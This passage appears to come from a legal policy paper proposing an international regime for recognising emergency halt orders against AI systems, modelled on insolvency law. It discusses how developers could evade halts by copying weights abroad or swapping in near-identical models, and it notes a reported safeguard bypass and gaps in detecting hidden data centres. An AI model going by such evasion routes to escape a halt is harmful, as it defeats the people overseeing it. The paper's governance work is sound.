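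The closest thing so far to a real halt order is the US Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and barred all foreign nationals from both models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, and pointed only to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. A foreign court asked to recognise such an order would lack both the text and the legal basis. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass.

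Anthropic obeyed the order, so no foreign court had to act. If it had refused while running Fable 5 on rented servers in Oslo, a Norwegian judge would have faced an unpublished order that cited no statute and had no end date. It is hard to see how the judge could have enforced it.

### Who may issue an order, and what it must contain

The Model Law counts some administrative bodies as foreign courts, and the EU's insolvency regulation lists the national procedures that qualify. An AI regime could combine these approaches by listing the authorities whose orders qualify for recognition. Each participating state would name one or two, such as the US Secretary of Homeland Security. South Africa's version of the Model Law applies only to countries that a minister designates, and no minister has ever designated one. This suggests that listing should be automatic unless another state objects within,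 say, 60 days.

Many states would have to create a power to order AI systems stopped before they could name an authority to use it. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of the 40 fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

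States would need a way to remove an authority from the list, because one that was independent when it joined might later take instructions from a president who wants to hurt a foreign competitor. Removal would need a notice period, so that a state couldn't use it to block an inconvenient order that had just arrived. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI development, roughly the time the fastest frontier data center took to build. Removal from the list could work with less notice, because a bad order would last only days and the receiving state could still refuse it on public policy grounds.

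Article 17 of the Model Law gives judges a short list of conditions for recognition. For a halt order, the conditions might be that it is temporary, includes reasons, and is open to review by an independent body in the issuing state. UNCITRAL's later model law on insolvency-related judgments (UNCITRAL, 2019) covers administrative decisions that have the same effect as court decisions, but it excludes interim measures of protection. A halt order is an interim measure, so the drafters of an AI regime would have to include such measures.

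Officials could meet a 90-minute deadline with a one-page statement instead of a judgment. In it they would identify the system, describe what it has done or is about to do, and explain why a weaker measure would not work. Fuller reasons could follow within 48 hours. California's proposed power would already require compelling evidence and the least restrictive measure, so officials there would have worked out most of that page before signing an order.

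### Which state has a strong enough connection?

Under the Model Law, only a case from the debtor's centre of main interests (COMI) brings an automatic stay. The equivalent for a halt order would be the state from which the developer controls the system, usually the one where the engineers and executives with access to it work. An order from that state could take effect automatically in every participating state. A state where the system only runs can halt it on its own territory without recognition, and could ask other states for discretionary relief, as the representative of a non-main proceeding does.

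This rule would favour the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. For example, a country whose power grid was under attack from an American model could only ask for help.

Under a broader rule in UNCITRAL's text on judgments, a court need not object to a foreign court's jurisdiction if it could have claimed jurisdiction on the same basis. The EU claims authority over any provider that places a model on its market. If EU courts applied the broader rule, they would therefore have to accept orders from any country where a model has customers, which could be nearly every country for a popular model. One overcautious government could then halt the model across the EU, and elsewhere if other states used the same rule. It seems safer to keep the broader rule for discretionary relief, where a judge can ask how serious the danger is in the state requesting help.

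Courts already disagree about orders with worldwide reach. Perez contrasts the Supreme Court of Canada, which upheld an order in *Equustek* that Google remove search results everywhere, with the EU's Court of Justice, which declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. An American court blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. A good connecting factor would not have prevented that, because the United States had never agreed to give such orders effect.

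### A standard certificate and a number to call

A foreign representative can prove that an insolvency case exists with a certified copy of the order that opened it, which the judge may presume to be authentic. For halt orders, participating states could agree on a single form, available in all their languages. The issuing authority would sign it digitally and name the developer, the system, the companies known to host it, the action required and the expiry date. Officials in the receiving state would presume that the order is valid in the issuing state and that the developer controls the system from that state, unless the developer produced evidence to the contrary.

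Identifying an AI system is harder than identifying a company, which has a registration number. A file of weights has a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one weight changes the code, and Perez notes that further training can make a derivative model hard to recognize. The form should therefore list customer accounts as well as fingerprints, and ask hosts to look for altered copies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, is a modest precedent. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, and requires reasonable efforts to find known identical copies.

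A form that can shut down an AI system within hours would attract criminals and hostile governments, who might forge one to shut down a hospital's AI system. Digital signatures are hard to forge, but someone could steal the signing key. The receiving official should therefore telephone the issuing authority before acting. In insolvency cases, UNCITRAL explains, the Model Law already expressly lets courts communicate directly with their foreign counterparts.

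A recognition regime for AI emergency orders would need officials on call at all hours, and most governments are probably not ready for that. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The most evident gaps included emergency response and the exchange of risk information across borders. Direct contact between officials also increases the number of people who could warn the developer, so a first call might leave out the developer's name. Officials could practise with invented cases.

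### Who has to obey

A halt order needs to bind more parties than an order under the House bill, which would bind only the company it names, but fewer than the Chapter 15 stay, which binds everyone. It could bind the developer and each named affiliate immediately, and any cloud company or data-center operator once that company receives the certificate. For domestic law, Perez similarly proposes emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure layer and a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at each site where a stop is possible.

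Sometimes officials won't know who is hosting a model. The English High Court faced a comparable problem in *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011), when it barred unidentified people from distributing intimate photographs from a woman's missing phone. A receiving state could likewise allow an order against whoever hosts a particular model, and serve it on hosts as officials identify them.

Cloud hosts could reasonably complain that they often cannot see what customers run on rented machines. A cautious host might therefore switch off far too many customers, who might then sue. To limit both problems, the regime could confine a host's first duty to the accounts listed on the certificate and protect a host that complies in good faith from claims for breach of contract.

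A developer might also comply in form only. When an American judge ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and put a warning screen in front of them. The judge held it in contempt. Perez cites the dispute to show how hard it is to enforce an order when the defendant controls how to carry it out. A developer under a halt order might stop the named model and start running a nearly identical one. An inspector's visit or the data center's electricity records would be better evidence of a halt than the developer's word.

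### Refusal and secret evidence

The regime should keep the Model Law's public policy exception, including the word "manifestly", which some legislatures dropped. UNCITRAL's text on judgments adds other grounds for refusing recognition, such as fraud, conflict with a local judgment and a lack of timely notice to the defendant. Most of these suit halt orders, but the notice requirement doesn't, because a warning could give the developer time to move the system. A right to a prompt hearing after the order could replace advance notice.

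If the grounds for refusing recognition are narrow, a court would have to enforce the order even when the receiving state's own experts consider the system harmless, and the government would have to explain to a hospital why its software had stopped. This is tolerable only for a few days. After that, the issuing state should have to satisfy a local judge that the danger is real. A foreign representative seeking recognition of an insolvency proceeding never has to meet such a requirement.

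The judge could also enforce only part of the order, as UNCITRAL's text on judgments allows. The hospital could then keep using an earlier version of the model while everyone else lost access. If local law lacks a measure in the order, the UNCITRAL text lets the court substitute the nearest equivalent, as long as its effect goes no further than the original's. At a minimum, every participating state would still have to stop the dangerous system, ban transfers of its weights and preserve its logs, so that developers gain nothing by moving.

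Secrecy becomes a problem once a judge has to examine the danger, because the evidence may reveal an intelligence source or a method of attack that others could copy. For the first few days, a halt regime could avoid this problem by following insolvency recognition and not reviewing the merits of the order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule among intelligence agencies that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's permission. Under that rule, a judge might see the evidence but be unable to show it to the developer.

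Developers would answer that nobody can rebut a case they haven't seen. One compromise would let the judge read everything, appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue the developer's side, and give the developer a summary. If the issuing state refused to show the evidence even to the judge, the halt would lapse at the end of its first period. This would occasionally release a dangerous system to protect a source, but that would be the issuing state's choice. The U.S. House bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, but has no rule on showing it to a foreign court.

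### How long a halt lasts, and who pays for a mistake

A foreign halt order should expire automatically, as interim relief does under the Model Law. Its effect abroad would end when the issuing state lifted it, or after 72 hours if that came first. A local judge could extend it for up to 30 days at a time. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of a central technical body can tighten some limits immediately in an emergency but needs approval to keep the change beyond 30 days. The June directive took 19 days to unwind, so one extension would have covered it.

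If a halt expires at a deadline, a dangerous system could resume merely because a court was slow. To prevent this, a request for an extension could keep the halt in force until the judge rules, for at most another week. A harder problem is that a government could renew its order indefinitely. Each renewal should require fresh evidence, and the second renewal should also require a decision from the independent reviewer in the issuing state.

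American judges can require a bond as a condition of relief in a Chapter 15 case, and UNCITRAL's model law on insolvency-related judgments lets a court require security while the original decision is under review. For halt orders, governments could commit in advance to pay compensation, but the House bill has no compensation clause.

In the earlier example, halting the model in Johor cost Malaysian firms $50 million and avoided an expected $1 billion of damage worldwide. If the United States issued the order, its share of the benefit would be about $250 million, because it produces about a quarter of the world's output. It could compensate the Malaysian firms in full and still gain. A state with less than 5 percent of world output would lose money by doing so. If issuing states had to pay alone, the smaller ones might therefore keep quiet about dangers they noticed, so a fund with contributions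 from all participants would work better.

Liability might also make officials too cautious. The fund could compensate hosts and users up to a fixed limit, whether or not the order turned out to be right, so that a hospital, for example, could be paid without anyone first having to admit a mistake. The developer would have a claim only if the authority had no reasonable basis for the order when it issued it.

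### Three ways for an order to take effect

Court recognition is the design closest to Chapter 15. It would involve a petition, a request for interim relief and a hearing in the receiving state. Local judges would keep control throughout, and few legislatures would find the procedure strange, but it would be slow.

Under a second design, the order would take effect as soon as a registry in the receiving state had checked the certificate. A local judge would then have 72 hours to confirm the halt, narrow it or end it. The Model Law has no such step. Companies would lose the use of their property before any local court had looked at the case, but for no more than three days, and the House bill would also make developers comply first. A ban on registering a second order on the same facts would stop a government from imposing one three-day halt after another.

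Full automatic recognition would follow the EU's insolvency regulation, and developers would take most objections to the issuing state's courts. This saves the most time, but a government would have to accept a foreign order that no local official had checked. Without a common court like the EU's, it might suit a small group of close allies, but probably not the United States and China.

### One order, three states

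Suppose a developer headquartered in state A is training copies of a model at three sites. It owns the data center in A. One subsidiary rents machines from a cloud company in B, which takes part in the regime, and another subsidiary does the same in C, which does not. At hour 0, A's authority orders a halt. The developer obeys in A, where officials can enter the data center, but insists that the order doesn't cover its subsidiaries. The cloud company in B obeys any order that binds it, and needs two hours to stop the training after it learns of one.

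The table gives hours after the order. The last column shows which times are assumptions.

| Event | Court recognition | Short automatic effect | Full automatic recognition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops in A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Reported deadline of the June 2026 directive |
| Petition or certificate arrives in B | 6 | 1 | 1 | Assumption |
| Order binds the cloud company in B | 24 at best, 102 at Hanjin's speed | 2 | 0, though it hears of the order at 1 | Assumption, except Hanjin's four days from petition to first American order |
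| Training stops in B | 26 to 104 | 4 | 3 | Assumption of two hours after notice |
| Someone rules on the developer's objections | 102 | 72 | 168, in A | Hanjin; assumption; the House bill's 48 hours to petition and five days to decide |
| Court in B decides on recognition | 510 to 894 | 72 | Only if someone asks it to refuse | 21 days' notice and the 37-day median in early Chapter 15 cases; assumption |
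| Training stops in C | No date | No date | No date | C has no duty to act |

The short automatic version stops the training in B only an hour later than full automatic recognition, and it gives the developer a hearing before a local judge within three days. Court recognition takes between 22 and 100 hours longer than the short automatic version. On these assumptions, the short automatic version is nearly as fast as the EU's approach and doesn't require a common court. The result depends heavily on the registry, because if it closed at weekends, an order made on a Friday evening might wait until Monday.

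Whether those extra hours matter depends on the system. If a training run lasts 100 days, 104 hours is about 4 percent of it, and a slow court might be acceptable unless the run is nearly complete. Copying a model abroad takes far less time. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. The developer could send three copies to C before the 90-minute deadline in A expired.

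The certificate should therefore reach the cloud company before the developer learns of the order, and it should first require the company to block large outgoing transfers. That would protect the copy in B. In A the developer owns the machines, so officials would have to deliver the order in person.

### What the regime could not reach

Training in C continues under all three versions. A can threaten the executives who live in A, and if engineers there have remote access, it can order them to shut down the machines in C. It can also stop exporting chips. If these measures fail, it has to negotiate with C's government, which may have attracted the data center by staying out of the regime.

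Even in B, officials can serve an order only on a host they have found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. It also cites Epoch AI estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have been traced to an owner, but only 15 percent of the total to a facility. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with subpoenas and electricity records should find more.

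Copied weights are an even harder problem. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. Perez explains that the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement, because an outsider can't readily confirm that no copy survives. Insolvency cases also involve hidden assets, and Sarra (2023) observes that other countries often recognize tools for tracing them too slowly to keep up with the assets. The problem is milder there because money recovered from a bank account is no longer in it, while someone who hands over a file of weights may have kept a copy.

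In some cases nobody can stop the system, so recognition would add nothing. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. The finding is therefore tentative, but it suggests that for AI agents a recognition regime would be much less useful without the duty to maintain a working way to stop them.

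The regime could not reach a developer that is itself a state. If a ministry in C trains a model on its own machines, a court in A or B has no practical means of stopping it, and state immunity generally shields a government's official acts from foreign courts. If the ministry rents chips from a private company in B, B could order the company to cut off the ministry's access, but C would treat that as a hostile act. Large powers would probably also insist on exempting their own military systems. The Model Law lets states exclude certain companies, such as banks, that have their own insolvency rules. A military exemption would leave out some of the most dangerous systems, but the largest powers might not join without it.

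### What proposed AI agreements would do instead

Published proposals for international AI agreements mostly cover what states promise to prevent and how others can verify it, with little on giving one state's order effect in another. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal or sovereignty problems.

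Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most relevant draft agreement. It would ban the largest training runs. Each state would have to halt and report any prohibited run it discovered in its jurisdiction, and the run could resume only with the approval of the central technical body. That body could also order a pause in an approved run that showed worrying capabilities. An international body would therefore hold the power to act across borders, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

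The draft answers the three-state problem, at least among its members. In its commentary's example, a company in one state has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and each state is responsible for preventing the part of the activity on its own territory. Non-members would lose access to AI chips, which would put more pressure on a state like C than a recognition regime could alone.

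The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be slower in an emergency than it looks. A government that suspected a hidden site in another member state would need both the United States and China to agree to a challenge inspection, and the host state would then have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A recognition regime would need less political will, since states could start with a few allies and a few kinds of order.

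Finke assumes that the parties to a treaty could not halt each other's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also mentions a more favourable possibility from earlier work, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. One state's decision would then take effect abroad immediately, without a certificate, a registry or a judge. But a government that would not accept a foreign order for 72 hours is unlikely to give another state such a key.
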